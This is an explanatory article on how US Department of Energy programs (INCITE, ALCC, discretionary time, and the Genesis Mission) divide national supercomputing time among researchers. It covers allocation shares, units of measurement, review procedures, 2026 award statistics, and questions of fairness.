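# Peer-reviewed allocation of national supercomputing time to researchers

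## What supercomputing time is and how a country shares it out

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers joined by a very fast network so that they can work on one problem at the same time. The largest cost more than almost any university could pay, so governments buy many of them and let researchers use them for free. Researchers ask for more time than the machines have, so experts usually read the proposals and judge which should get time, as they do for grants and journal articles.

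The US Department of Energy runs two such programs. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) gives very large amounts of time to a few dozen projects a year, and ALCC (the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, named after the department's Advanced Scientific Computing Research office) favors work close to the department's missions. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and its partner countries jointly buy supercomputers, issues its own calls for proposals. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, a newer US program, spreads AI computing among many more researchers in smaller allocations. All four use expert review, but their purposes differ considerably.

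### Nodes, node-hours and GPU-hours

Each computer inside a supercomputer is called a node. Frontier, the largest machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has 9,856 nodes (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*). Each Frontier node has one conventional processor and four accelerators. The accelerators are descended from graphics chips (GPUs) and do most of the arithmetic, in both physics simulations and AI.

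A node-hour is one node in use for one hour. In an example from NERSC, the department's computing center in Berkeley, California, a job that holds 100 nodes for five hours is charged 500 node-hours. If a researcher reserves 100 nodes and the program runs on only one, NERSC still charges for all 100. The center then multiplies the charge by a priority factor, which raises it for urgent jobs and lowers it for some jobs that can survive an interruption.

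A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, and people who work on AI mostly count in these. Converting node-hours to GPU-hours is sometimes simple. On one small cluster at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, LCRC (the center that runs it) counts one node-hour as eight GPU-hours. The conversion is less clear on Frontier, where each node has four accelerators with two chips apiece. OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*, a guide for Frontier's users, advises programmers to think of these as eight separate GPUs. A Frontier node-hour can therefore be counted as either four or eight GPU-hours, and a comparison that ignores this can be wrong by a factor of two.

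Neither unit measures how much calculation gets done. That is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (each roughly one addition or multiplication), and the size of an AI training run is usually given as its total FLOP. The number of FLOP in a node-hour depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic. In its assessment of operations in 2024, OLCF, the Oak Ridge center, reported that Frontier reached 1.353 exaflops, or 1.353 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, on the standard test for scientific computing, which demands high precision. That is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per node-hour. On a second test, which mixes in the low-precision arithmetic that AI training can tolerate, the machine reached 11.39 exaflops. A node-hour can therefore provide about eight times as many operations to one user as to another because of the arithmetic alone, and the total also depends on how well each user's program is written.

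Hours on different machines are not equivalent. INCITE awards time in each machine's own node-hours and does not let a project move hours between machines.

### Why an allocation is time and not money

An allocation is a grant of computing time to a named project for a fixed period. NERSC's *Allocations Overview and Eligibility* compares it to a bank account from which each job withdraws time. The project pays nothing for this time. When its account is empty, the project can keep submitting jobs to NERSC only through the lowest-priority queue, which does not charge the account.

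Unlike money in a bank, computing hours can't be saved. If LCRC grants a project an extra 25,000 node-hours and the project uses 10,000 of them, the other 15,000 expire at the end of the quarter. An hour in which a node sat idle can't be given to a later project. An unused award is therefore a loss to everyone it displaced, a problem that programs awarding money mostly don't have.

An allocation also does not pay salaries, so a team must fund those from elsewhere. INCITE considers requests regardless of the source of that funding. Berrill and colleagues tell applicants that the average award is equivalent to several million dollars. The median INCITE award on Frontier for 2026 was 700,000 node-hours, about what the entire machine can supply in three days. The main exception to free use is work that a team wants to keep proprietary, for which INCITE charges the full cost.

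### Dividing the machine before choosing the projects

A country shares out supercomputing time in two steps. First, somebody divides a machine's time among programs. Then each program picks the projects that will use its share. Most discussion of fairness concerns only the second step.

*Accessing ASCR Facilities*, from the DOE Office of Science, describes how the Department of Energy divides its supercomputing time. The department treats the two "leadership" centers, at Oak Ridge and Argonne, differently from NERSC, which mainly serves research that the department funds.

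| Program | Who makes the choice | Oak Ridge and Argonne | NERSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Managers of the two leadership centers, subject to the department's approval | up to 60% | none |
| ALCC | Program managers in the department | 30% | 10% |
| Mission programs | Program managers in the department | none | 80% |
| Director's discretionary time | Each center's own management | up to 10% | 10% |

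DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for ALCC offers "10% to 30%" of the time on each machine. The table explains this range, since ALCC's share is 10% at NERSC and 30% at the leadership centers.

A center's management awards director's discretionary time directly. It goes mostly to tests and small projects, and to newcomers who need to try their programs on the machine before they compete for more time. The average discretionary award on Frontier in 2024 was roughly 28,800 node-hours, a small fraction of a typical INCITE award, though a few were 500,000 or more. Anyone can apply in any month, so it is also the quickest of the three ways to get time.

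The percentages apply to allocatable time, which is the hours a machine can offer to projects in a year after maintenance and reserved use. Frontier's 9,856 nodes could in principle supply 86 million node-hours a year, but if the 37 million that INCITE awarded for 2026 is 60% of the allocatable total, that total is about 62 million. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because nodes stand idle while a job that needs thousands of them waits for enough to come free. In 2024 Frontier was available for 83.6 million node-hours and ran jobs for 72.5 million. Some of the gap also looks like caution by the center, because INCITE projects used 43.4 million node-hours that year against a commitment of 38.8 million.

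The Oak Ridge center must report in its yearly assessment whether it kept to the agreed shares, so the shares constrain the people who run the machine. For 2024 it reported that 61.8% of the time delivered on Frontier went to INCITE, 28.1% to ALCC and 10.1% to discretionary projects. A second tally in the same document differs slightly, at 63%, 27% and 10%. The shares can change. Until 2024 the department's Exascale Computing Project, which developed software for machines of this size, also had a claim on Frontier's hours.

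Before reviewers can award time on a supercomputer, someone has to decide which program will offer it. Nobody had made that decision for Summit, Frontier's predecessor, when Oak Ridge, which had planned to retire it in 2023, chose to run it for one more year. Neither INCITE nor ALCC had offered any time on it for 2024, so researchers had no way to apply to use it. The center got the department's agreement in September 2023, created a one-year program, and gave time to 108 of the 169 projects that applied.

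### How the shares came about

Free access on a national scale began in the United States in the mid-1980s, when the National Science Foundation set up five supercomputer centers for academic researchers, most of whom had previously had no way to use such machines. Until 2004, the Department of Energy's large computers mainly served research that the department funded. That year it started INCITE, which, according to the DOE Office of Science, set aside 10% of the office's high-end computing for the broad scientific community, including private industry, and did not require the department to fund the work. Congress also passed the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act that year, and INCITE still cites it as the basis for granting access through competition and merit review. The department then planned to allocate at least 80% of the time on its new leadership machines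 through INCITE.

It did so for a few years and then drew back. Helland (2009) explained the change to the department's advisory committee in *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy*. Outside reviewers of INCITE had recommended separating open science at the largest scale from the department's own demanding computing, and giving the department's work a significant share of the time, though less than half. The new policy set aside 60% to 85% of the hours for INCITE and 5% to 30% for a new program, ALCC, which replaced a reserve of up to 10% controlled by the head of the Office of Science.

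The 2009 policy therefore gave INCITE at least 60%, but INCITE (2024) now puts the program's share at "up to 60%". ALCC's share is now at the top of its old range. Proposal reviewers did not decide this shift, which has probably done more to determine who uses these machines than any single year's panels. New hardware may bring the next change. INCITE's call for 2027 covers only Frontier and Aurora, Argonne's largest machine, while DOE Office of Science's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) lists several newer systems, including Lux, which the department is developing with the chipmaker AMD. If machines like these stay outside the 60/30/10 rule, INCITE's share of the department's total computing will shrink even though its percentage under the rule does not change.

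### Merit review, technical assessment and oversubscription

Once a program has its hours, it has to choose projects, and both INCITE and ALCC ask two separate questions about each proposal.

In merit review, experts in the field judge a proposal's scientific quality and likely impact. In technical assessment, the computing center checks that the project can use the machine it asks for. Much of this check concerns scaling, which is how much faster a program runs on more nodes. Suppose a program takes ten hours on 100 nodes, or 1,000 node-hours. If it scaled perfectly, it would finish the same problem in one hour on 1,000 nodes and still use 1,000 node-hours. If it scaled poorly, it might take eight hours and use 8,000 node-hours, because most of the nodes would spend their time waiting for results from the others. Applicants provide measurements to show where their own program falls between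 these two cases.

Under INCITE's policy, peer reviewers first identify the proposals with the highest impact, and the technical assessment then determines whether those are ready to run. A good technical assessment can never earn an award by itself. A team with strong science but an unready program may instead get some discretionary time to prepare for another attempt. This seems sensible, since a center can help researchers fix slow software but can do much less about a dull research question. However, the approach depends on panels being able to tell which science will matter, and the evidence on that is mixed.

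Oversubscription is the ratio of time requested to time available. For 2026, applicants to INCITE requested 82 million node-hours on Frontier, about 2.2 times what the program could allocate. The ratio was about 1.8 on Aurora and 2.8 on Polaris, a smaller machine at Argonne. OLCF (2026) reported that researchers requested more than 141 million node-hours in total and that 75 projects received time.

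The "time available" in these ratios is INCITE's share, not the whole machine. Set against all of Frontier's allocatable hours, the same 82 million requested hours would be an oversubscription of about 1.3, before adding the requests that went to ALCC and to the center's director. The first step of the sharing therefore partly determines how competitive the second looks. Moving ten percentage points of the machine's time from ALCC to INCITE would lower INCITE's ratio and raise ALCC's, with no change in total capacity. The hours requested may also differ from the hours needed, because applicants who expect a cut have a reason to ask for too much, and people who expect a refusal may never apply. A ratio of 2.2 shows that the program can't meet the requests it receives, but it is a poor measure of how much computing time researchers could put to good use.

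A program in this position can accept fewer projects or give each one less time. INCITE does both. It turns down some proposals and trims the requests of those it accepts, but tries to leave each team enough time to do something significant.

### A limit set by law

Supercomputing time has so far been scarce because budgets are limited. A government buys a machine of a certain size, and researchers want more time than it can provide. Some proposals for governing AI would add another limit, a compute cap, which restricts by law or treaty how much AI computing a country or company may own or use. A country under such a cap would have to divide its allowance among companies, government bodies and researchers. The public-science share is the part it would reserve for openly published research.

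This is the same basic problem the Department of Energy faces: fixing the shares first, then choosing the projects. But a rejected applicant could have fewer alternatives. A team that INCITE turns down today can try ALCC or a university cluster, or rent chips from a cloud company if it has the money. Under a strict cap, those other routes could draw on the same national allowance, and a refusal might be final. Programs like INCITE, ALCC, EuroHPC's calls and the NAIRR pilot grew up to share out machines that governments had chosen to buy. The question is whether they could run the public-science share of a total that the law does not allow to grow.

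## Choosing the strongest science by expert panel: INCITE

INCITE follows the view that time on a country's largest supercomputers should go to the research with the greatest potential impact, regardless of who funds it or where the team works. The program therefore makes a small number of very large awards. According to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, they are often 100 times the size of awards from more widely available programs.

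The argument for large awards is strongest when a calculation can't be split into small pieces. Rommie Amaro's team at the University of California, San Diego has 1,228,800 node-hours on Frontier in 2026 to simulate the entire HIV-1 virus with a model of about 250 million atoms. If INCITE had divided that time equally among 100 teams, each would have had the full machine for an hour and a quarter. Those teams might have done useful work, but unlike Amaro's, most of them could probably have done it on smaller computers.

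INCITE is open for the same reason. If the goal is the best science, excluding foreign teams or researchers funded by other agencies only leaves reviewers with fewer good proposals to choose from. The Department of Energy also runs ALCC to address the objection that American taxpayers paid for the machines and have priorities of their own.

In 2008 ASCR, the department's computing research office, told INCITE applicants that it chose proposals "solely on the basis of scientific merit". Barb Helland, a department official, managed the program at the time, according to a review for ASCAC, the department's advisory committee on scientific computing. The Oak Ridge and Argonne centers now manage it jointly and weigh a few other aims alongside merit.

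The amount of computing time available through INCITE has grown greatly since then. About a quarter of a billion processor-hours were available for 2009, and *INCITE Overview* (White, 2012) reported 1.7 billion core-hours for 2012. The number of projects has been fairly steady in recent years. INCITE made 75 awards for 2024, which HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* (2023) described as a record, 81 for 2025 (Argonne National Laboratory, *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects*), and 75 again for 2026.

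### Applying for 2027

INCITE accepted new proposals for 2027 from April 8 to June 15, 2026. Researchers at universities, laboratories, companies and government agencies in any country could apply. Foreign teams do not need an American partner. Applicants name their main source of funding, but INCITE gives no credit for funding from the department. The department has to approve every project, and the centers can't accept classified information or data that identify individual people.

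Most winners nevertheless work in the United States. Of the 75 people leading projects in 2026, six work elsewhere, in Australia, Britain, France, Israel and Spain. Another 24 work at the department's own laboratories, including 12 at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Without the same breakdown for applicants, it is hard to know whether this reflects the reviewers' choices or who submits proposals.

In its 2027 call, INCITE expected awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora. Teams wanting more had to explain why. INCITE steered teams wanting less than a fifth of an average award toward ALCC or discretionary time, unless they could make a strong case for needing these machines. The lower limit does not seem strict, since INCITE gave the same range for 2026 and about a quarter of that year's Frontier awards were for fewer than 500,000 node-hours.

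A project should also need a large part of the machine at once. INCITE suggests about 20% of the machine's computing, memory, network or storage. On Frontier, 20% of the nodes is nearly 2,000, and a team using that many would use up the median 2026 award of 700,000 node-hours in about 15 days. Applicants can instead propose thousands of smaller, related runs, provided they have software to manage them and would otherwise wait impossibly long for the answer. INCITE will probably refuse if the runs could finish in a reasonable time on a smaller computer.

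The main part of a proposal is at most 15 pages long. Typically about four pages explain why the research matters, six set out its goals and methods, and five cover the computing. Applicants add a table showing how many node-hours each milestone needs. Berrill and colleagues advise them to make the connection between runs and milestones very clear, because the people making the awards use it to decide what to keep when they can't grant the whole request.

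### How reviewers judge a proposal

INCITE sorts proposals into panels by discipline. The 2026 round had 109 reviewers, many of whom had served in earlier years. According to INCITE, at least half of the panelists are fellows of scientific societies or laboratories, department heads, or senior managers at other research facilities. Typically 10–15% work outside the United States and 5–10% work in industry. Each proposal has one primary and two secondary reviewers. The panel then meets in person to discuss the proposals and agree on ratings and rankings. Reviewers with a conflict of interest leave the discussion. A separate panel on data and AI may also assess a proposal if its expertise is relevant.

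In its reviewer questionnaire, INCITE (2026) first asks what important problem the project addresses and how likely a large allocation is to produce a high-impact advance. It then asks how the work compares with other research in its field, including in originality, and what its broader impact would be, which for a company can mean economic or strategic value. Reviewers also consider the method, the team's qualifications and whether the requested hours are reasonable.

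Importance and likelihood of success can conflict. INCITE describes its mission as supporting "high-risk, high-payoff science", but a reviewer who takes likelihood seriously will mark down a risky project. The program sets no formula for weighing the two, so two careful reviewers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about a proposal.

Comparing proposals across disciplines is even harder. A panel of astrophysicists can rank proposals about supernovas, but it isn't well placed to judge whether the best of them deserves time more than a drug design project. INCITE tells applicants to write for general scientific readers as well as specialists, which helps a little.

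While the panels consider the science, at least one specialist from each center reads every proposal for the technical assessment. The specialists want measurements from the program the team will use, run on a problem like the one it will solve, including the time spent reading and writing files. An AI team can show how many training examples it processes per second as it adds nodes, and whether the model still learns properly at that scale. INCITE says such measurements are "not a requirement" but that competitive proposals will have them, so applicants would be wise to treat them as required.

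### Who makes the decision

An awards committee of the two centers' directors, their directors of science, other senior managers and INCITE's own manager makes the final choice. The committee starts with the panels' ranking of the proposals. It can then consider other aims, such as encouraging underrepresented communities to use supercomputers, and it reduces some requests so that more teams receive time.

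This puts a lot of trust in the centers' managers. They know what their machines can do, but the department also judges them on how well they run those machines, which might make them cautious about difficult projects. Some of the proposals come from colleagues at their own laboratories. The panel rankings limit the managers' freedom, but applicants can't easily check how closely the managers followed them. Applicants receive the reviewers' reports and the technical assessments without the ratings or rankings. They can appeal if they think there was a procedural or clerical error, but INCITE allocates all its time at once, so an applicant who wins an appeal has to wait for time to become available.

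Since 2022, INCITE has committed 10% of allocatable time to an early-career track for researchers who are within ten years of their doctorate and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same scientific and technical review as all others, and the committee then considers the good ones separately.

The other group consists of teams with multi-year awards. An award can last up to three years, but the team must apply for renewal each year. Reviewers mainly check whether the team met its milestones and is on track for the next ones, and whether the project has changed. INCITE has declined some renewals because the team made too little progress or its work no longer needed such a large machine.

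Companies go through the same review. Using its own software or input data doesn't by itself make a company pay the full-cost charge for proprietary work, so it can still compute for free if it leaves the results open. Company employees lead four of the 2026 projects, including one at GE Aerospace on aircraft engines and one at Type One Energy on a fusion power plant design.

### The 2026 round

INCITE (2025) announced that it had chosen the 75 projects for 2026 from 143 proposals. The program's managers later reported 142 proposals, and 13 early-career awards instead of 14. The table uses the later figures, from Berrill and colleagues, and assumes that every early-career applicant submitted a new proposal, as the eligibility rule implies.

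| Applicants for 2026 | Proposals | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career, new | 37 | 13 | 35% |
| Others, new | 85 | 43 | 51% |
| All new proposals | 122 | 56 | 46% |
| Renewals | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Total | 142 | 75 | 53% |

The overall success rate of 53% overstates a first-time applicant's chances because it includes renewals, 95% of which succeeded. That rate is probably high partly because INCITE's manager has to approve a team before it can submit a renewal. New proposals succeeded 46% of the time, which is still much better than the one-quarter to one-third that INCITE gives as the historical norm.

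INCITE also publishes a fact sheet for each winning project. There are 75 for 2026, matching the announcement. A count of 77 also circulates, possibly because the bookmarks in INCITE's file of fact sheets are numbered up to 77, with one more unnumbered. Three of the bookmarked projects have no sheet. One of these, a study of extreme weather led by William Collins of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, appeared in the November announcement with 210,000 node-hours on Polaris, so the list of winners seems to have changed afterward.

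The 75 sheets list awards totaling 37.6 million node-hours on Frontier, 29.3 million on Aurora and 2.4 million on Polaris. Together these come to 69.4 million, or about 49% of the more than 141 million that applicants requested. Renewals account for 20.1 million of the hours awarded. Adding hours from different machines is crude, but the share awarded was also fairly close to half on each of the two large machines, at 46% on Frontier and 55% on Aurora.

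These totals suggest that INCITE rations its time mostly by turning proposals down. The average proposal asked for about 1 million node-hours, and the average award was about 925,000. Unless the winners had asked for unusually large amounts, the committee can't have cut their requests by much. Reviewers considered 88% of the proposals meritorious, or about 125, so around 50 meritorious proposals received nothing.

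INCITE planned to tell applicants in November 2026 whether they had won time for 2027, with access starting on February 1. It had apparently not announced the winners publicly by early December.

### What the AI projects received

Most INCITE projects simulate something physical, such as a turbulent fluid, a nucleus or a galaxy, and many use AI as a tool. But training a large AI model seems to be the main purpose of eight of the 75 projects for 2026. These eight projects have 7.8 million node-hours in total, about 11% of all the node-hours allocated.

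One project, led by Venkatasubramanian Viswanathan of the University of Michigan, has 1 million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models for materials. Foundation models are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. The team's models will combine several types of information about a material to predict how it behaves. Finding a new material and bringing it into use often takes decades. The team hopes to let researchers first screen millions of candidates by computer for uses such as batteries and electronics.

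AuroraGPT, led by Rick Stevens of Argonne, has 3 million node-hours on Aurora, the year's largest award on any single machine. Its team is training language models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters (the numbers a model learns) on general text, computer code and scientific data. The team then plans to refine the models into assistants for scientists and test them on scientific tasks. The fact sheet describes this as a pilot project to develop methods that other scientists can use.

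The awards can also be large in AI terms. Pei Zhang's team at Oak Ridge has 650,000 node-hours on Frontier to train a model of turbulence, and has already run its software at 1.1 exaflops on 32,768 GPUs. If it sustained that rate for the whole award, the training would use about 3 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The range is wide because it is unclear from the fact sheet which of two ways the team used to count Frontier's GPUs.

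None of the 75 projects is mainly about AI safety. Perhaps nobody proposed one, or such work rarely needs a fifth of Frontier at once. Either way, a program that selects for very large computations will tend to miss important research that needs only moderate ones.

### Whether the rules favor established teams

To win time on Frontier, a team has to show that its software will run well on it. This is easy for a group that had time last year, but a newcomer first needs access to a similar machine and people who can adapt the software to it. The team should also already be in place. In their checklist, Berrill and colleagues contrast researchers who are still waiting to hire a postdoc with those whose main participants have committed. Critics can reasonably suspect that INCITE selects for preparation as much as for the importance of the question.

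The list of winners gives some support for this, since some projects listed as "new" come from researchers who have had INCITE time before. Yong Zhao of Argonne led a renewed particle physics project with 600,000 node-hours on Aurora in 2025, according to INCITE (2024), and leads a "new" one with 1 million in 2026. Silvia Crivelli's project at Lawrence Berkeley, also listed as new, will train a medical language model on the health records of US veterans. Her team built two earlier versions with a previous INCITE allocation.

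All eight AI projects devoted to training large models include a researcher from Argonne or Oak Ridge, and people at those laboratories lead five of them. Only about a third of the other projects include anyone from either laboratory. This suggests that an AI team without such a connection starts at a disadvantage. It doesn't prove favoritism, because the two laboratories employ many of the people who know how to train models on these unusual machines, and outsiders have good reason to recruit them.

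INCITE responds that newcomers can prepare with discretionary time. OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* notes that applicants often use this time to make the measurements their proposals need, and INCITE recommends requesting it at least two months before the deadline. The awards seem large enough for this. A one-hour test on 2,000 nodes uses 2,000 node-hours, so the average discretionary award on Frontier in 2024, roughly 28,800 node-hours, would have covered 14 such tests.

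Researchers can also work their way up to INCITE through other programs, although they have to win several competitions to do so. Emad Tajkhorshid of the University of Illinois used time from Summit's extra year of operation to work out how a protein moves a molecule through a cell's outer membrane, and his 2026 INCITE project studies how two drug-like compounds interfere with that movement. A team at Brookhaven National Laboratory used time from NERSC and other programs for its smaller calculations before using INCITE for the largest ones.

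The early-career track has a more mixed record. Its 13 winners received 16% of INCITE's hours for 2026, above the 10% commitment, but early-career applicants succeeded only 35% of the time, against 51% for other new proposals. The panels gave 33 of the 37 early-career proposals a high or middling merit rating, so they don't seem to have thought the work was poor. The gap could come from rankings among the good proposals, from the technical assessment, or, since the numbers are small, from chance. Separate consideration clearly didn't give early-career applicants an easier route than other applicants had.

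The track's eligibility rule also fits this objection poorly. A young researcher in a famous group can qualify, but an experienced scientist who earned a doctorate more than ten years ago can't, even one who has never used a supercomputer and may need the most help. INCITE assigns every winning project a specialist who knows the machines, but someone new to them needs that advice before writing the proposal. The program has recently begun offering support for developing proposals, which probably answers the objection better than reserving more hours would.

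## Putting national missions first: ALCC and the Genesis Mission

ALCC, the Department of Energy's other large allocation program, is based on the view that publicly owned computers should serve goals the government has chosen. Reviewers advise on the quality of proposals, and officials decide which to support. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up research with AI, goes further, because the department first published a list of problems and then asked for teams to work on them.

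Supporters of this view point out that taxpayers bought Frontier and Aurora through a department responsible for energy, nuclear security and much of American physics. If the department's fusion program needs simulations to design an experiment, they argue, it would be strange for that work to lose its place on the department's own machine to a slightly more original study of galaxies. A panel of scientists can judge which proposal is better science, but it has no special authority on which problems the country most needs to solve.

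### How ALCC chooses its projects

According to the Department of Energy's Office of Science, ALCC supports risky but potentially valuable projects that advance the department's mission, respond to national emergencies or broaden the community of researchers able to use its largest computers. Relevance to the mission seems to be required even for projects that serve one of the other two aims, because the department's *ALCC FAQ* lists research unrelated to the mission among the grounds for rejection without review.

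The department's ten priority areas include particle physics, fusion, biology, and both fossil and renewable energy, so many projects could reasonably apply to either ALCC or INCITE.

Applicants must already have funding for their research, from the department or another source. ALCC first offered three-year awards in 2026–27, and a team that wants one needs funding for all three years. This rule stops ALCC from giving hours to a team that can't pay anyone to use them. It also excludes researchers who have a promising idea but no grant, and it gives a field's funders some control over who can compute in it.

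Applicants then have to say which part of the department their work serves and name a sponsor, such as a program manager, who oversees a field's research grants. The department warns that projects without input from the sponsoring program "will not be competitive". This can work against the aim of bringing in new users, who are the least likely to know anyone at the department.

For 2026–27, ALCC accepted proposals from November 17, 2025 to January 26, 2026. According to the Department of Energy's *Proposal Submission Information*, each proposal is reviewed by the department's program managers and by outside experts in the science and in supercomputing. They consider its scientific merit, its relevance to the mission and whether it would broaden the community of users. Applicants can suggest one or two reviewers and name people they don't want.

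Computing specialists at Oak Ridge, Argonne and NERSC also assess the proposals. ALCC is more lenient than INCITE at this step because it does not require applicants to show that their programs scale well, although they should include measurements if they have them. This leniency probably helps newcomers more than ALCC's stated aim of broadening the community.

A working group inside the department makes the final choice. Its members are ALCC's program manager, program managers from across the department, and the leaders of the department's computing research office. They select projects using the reviewers' comments and "agency/office priorities", and the department publishes no formula for weighing the two. A proposal on a current priority can therefore beat one that the reviewers preferred, which is how the program should work under the view that national missions come first.

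ALCC is more open than INCITE in one respect, because applicants can ask for their reviewers' scores as well as their comments. A team can therefore find out that it scored well and still lost. But it can't see the winners' scores, so it can't tell whether priorities decided the outcome.

ALCC limits proprietary work more strictly than INCITE does. It rejects fully proprietary projects and lets companies keep some of their work private only if they release a meaningful set of results and data to the public.

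### What ALCC has to give

The table compares ALCC's estimated pools for July 2026 to June 2027 with the hours INCITE awarded for calendar year 2026. Perlmutter is NERSC's main machine, and some of its nodes have no GPUs.

| Machine | ALCC pool, node-hours | INCITE awards, node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 20 million | 37.6 million |
| Aurora | 16 million | 29.3 million |
| Polaris | 1 million | 2.4 million |
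| Perlmutter, GPU nodes | 1.25 million | none |
| Perlmutter, CPU nodes | 2.25 million | none |

On the two largest machines ALCC has a little over half as many hours as INCITE, about what the 30% and 60% shares imply.

ALCC caps the amount a project can request on each machine and may reject a larger request without review, whereas INCITE only asks for a justification. The Department of Energy also tells teams that want very large allocations to try INCITE. ALCC's 2025 round still awarded over 38 million node-hours to 56 projects (Department of Energy, 2025). The average award was about 680,000 node-hours, roughly three-quarters of INCITE's average for 2026.

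The largest awards are well above that average. Thomas Blum of the University of Connecticut leads a project on the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. According to the Department of Energy's *ALCC Factsheets 2025* (2025), his team received 2 million node-hours each on Frontier and Aurora. About a tenth of the node-hours ALCC awarded that year therefore went to a question in basic physics with no obvious use in energy or security. Putting the mission first did not exclude the project, because the department counts particle physics as part of its mission.

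The 2025 winners came from 14 universities, 10 laboratories and 8 companies. Their subjects ranged from fusion and semiconductors to cancer screening. One group of projects on turbines might eventually save airlines 130 million gallons of fuel a year.

Projects at one center suggest that ALCC draws on a different group of researchers from INCITE. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Department of Energy announces 25 projects awarded access to Argonne supercomputers* lists ten project leaders at the department's laboratories, seven at companies, seven at universities and one at the Flatiron Institute, a private research center in New York. Companies lead 28% of these projects, compared with about 5% of INCITE's for 2026. Three of the seven company projects come from firms trying to build fusion reactors or from General Atomics' work on fusion turbulence, as one would expect of a program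 run by an energy department.

At least four of the 25 projects are mainly about large AI models. One, led by Emmanouil Koukoumidis of the AI company Oumi, is about alignment, or getting models to behave as their developers intend. INCITE has no project mainly about alignment in 2026. Oumi's time is on the smaller Polaris, so the project could be an example of useful AI research that doesn't need a fifth of Frontier.

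The department promised decisions on the 2026–27 round by May 29, 2026, for awards due to begin on July 1. It had announced the 2025 winners on July 8, 2025, but by early December 2026 it had apparently made no similar announcement for 2026.

### How the Genesis Mission chose its projects

ALCC gives computing time to people who already have money. The Genesis Mission offers money first and promises computing afterward.

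In March 2026 the Department of Energy issued a call for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), with $293.76 million available for work on 21 topics, including fusion, critical minerals, quantum computing and microchip design. Small teams could request $500,000 to $750,000 to spend nine months testing whether AI improved some piece of research. Large teams could propose three-year projects, and the department expected to pay about $6 million to $15 million for each. After six months, officials would decide whether each small project could compete to become a large one.

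The department required each team to include different kinds of institutions. A small team needed partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities or nonprofits, so two universities could not apply by themselves. A large team needed both a laboratory and a company. Foreign institutions could join a team but not lead one.

Reviewers gave the most weight to scientific or technical merit and impact, then to the method, and then to the team. For basic research, they also considered how well a project would achieve "AI advantage". So the government chose the method as well as the problems, and a team with a better approach that didn't use AI could not compete.

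A department official then selected the projects. The official had to consider the reviewers' findings and could also consider the department's priorities, the balance of its research and the value of partnerships. In April the department added the availability of computing to these factors, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). The official could now turn down a well-reviewed project because it needed too many hours.

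On July 22 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from what it called the largest response to a funding call in its history. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 168 projects led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. Many more companies, 157, are taking part as partners. The department still had to negotiate the awards and could withdraw any of them.

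In October it added 12 large projects, worth $159 million, and six small ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297. The July and October selections add up to 296, so one more was probably added in between. The October group includes a model of a fusion device that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, but also an MIT project on the forces between quarks, which is far from any commercial use.

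### Where the Genesis projects get their computing

In the Department of Energy's *Informational Webinar* (2026), officials explained that they would allocate computing time for Genesis projects through a separate process after making the funding awards. The grants do not include a fixed number of node-hours, and applicants described the computing they would need only to help the department plan. Officials expected requests to exceed supply. The time might come from the department's laboratories, private partners, or both.

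One clear advantage of the Genesis Mission is that the same department decides on both grants and computing time, and it has told applicants that it wants funded projects to succeed. A researcher who depends on ALCC has to win a grant from one set of reviewers and computing time from another, and may get the grant but not the computing time.

But the timetable is tight. The department told small teams to budget for July 2026 to March 2027 but selected most of them three weeks after that period began. They could not wait for an ordinary ALCC award, which takes over five months from the proposal deadline to the first day of computing. If the separate process took even two months, a team would lose much of its time to produce results before the six-month decision.

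The department does not seem to have said publicly which machines the projects will use. It promised winners access to supercomputers at its laboratories and partner facilities, which could mean Frontier and Aurora, newer systems such as Lux at Oak Ridge, or commercial clouds.

The 60/30/10 division of Frontier's time sets none aside for the Genesis Mission, so if the projects use Frontier, their hours must come from an existing share. They could come from ALCC, which the department describes as serving "administration priorities" as well as those of the Office of Science. They could also come from director's discretionary time, which centers may use for their own strategic goals. But even Frontier's entire discretionary share, roughly 6 million node-hours a year, would give 297 projects only about 21,000 each. Using all of it would also leave nothing for the newcomers who need that time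 to prepare for INCITE.

New machines would avoid this conflict, and at least some of the mission's computing is new. Skinner reported that the Defense Department is developing a computing system for biosecurity with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, costing $30 million in fiscal year 2026 and a projected $150 million in 2027. But that system serves the Defense Department's part of the mission, and there is no sign that the 297 projects can use it.

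Private partners will probably supply some of the rest. Department of Energy (2026) announced over $800 million in commitments from members of the mission's consortium, a partnership of companies, universities and laboratories, but only part of this is likely to be computing. Burt (2026) reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that Microsoft would provide $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years. Split equally among the 297 projects, that would be about $135,000 each, far less than an average INCITE award is worth. This might be plenty for a team that mostly uses existing AI models, but it would not be enough to train a large one.

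### What direction by officials achieves

Supporters of directing computing time toward national missions can point to ALCC's origin. Outside reviewers who examined INCITE, a merit-based program, thought that merit alone left out something important. They recommended a separate share for the department's work, and the department then created ALCC.

Accountability is another argument for letting the department direct computing time. Congress can ask the energy secretary why the department put so much computing into fusion, and it can change the budget if it dislikes the answer. Nobody can hold an anonymous reviewer responsible in the same way. The Genesis Mission also published its topics before anyone applied, so outsiders can compare the winning projects with the stated goals.

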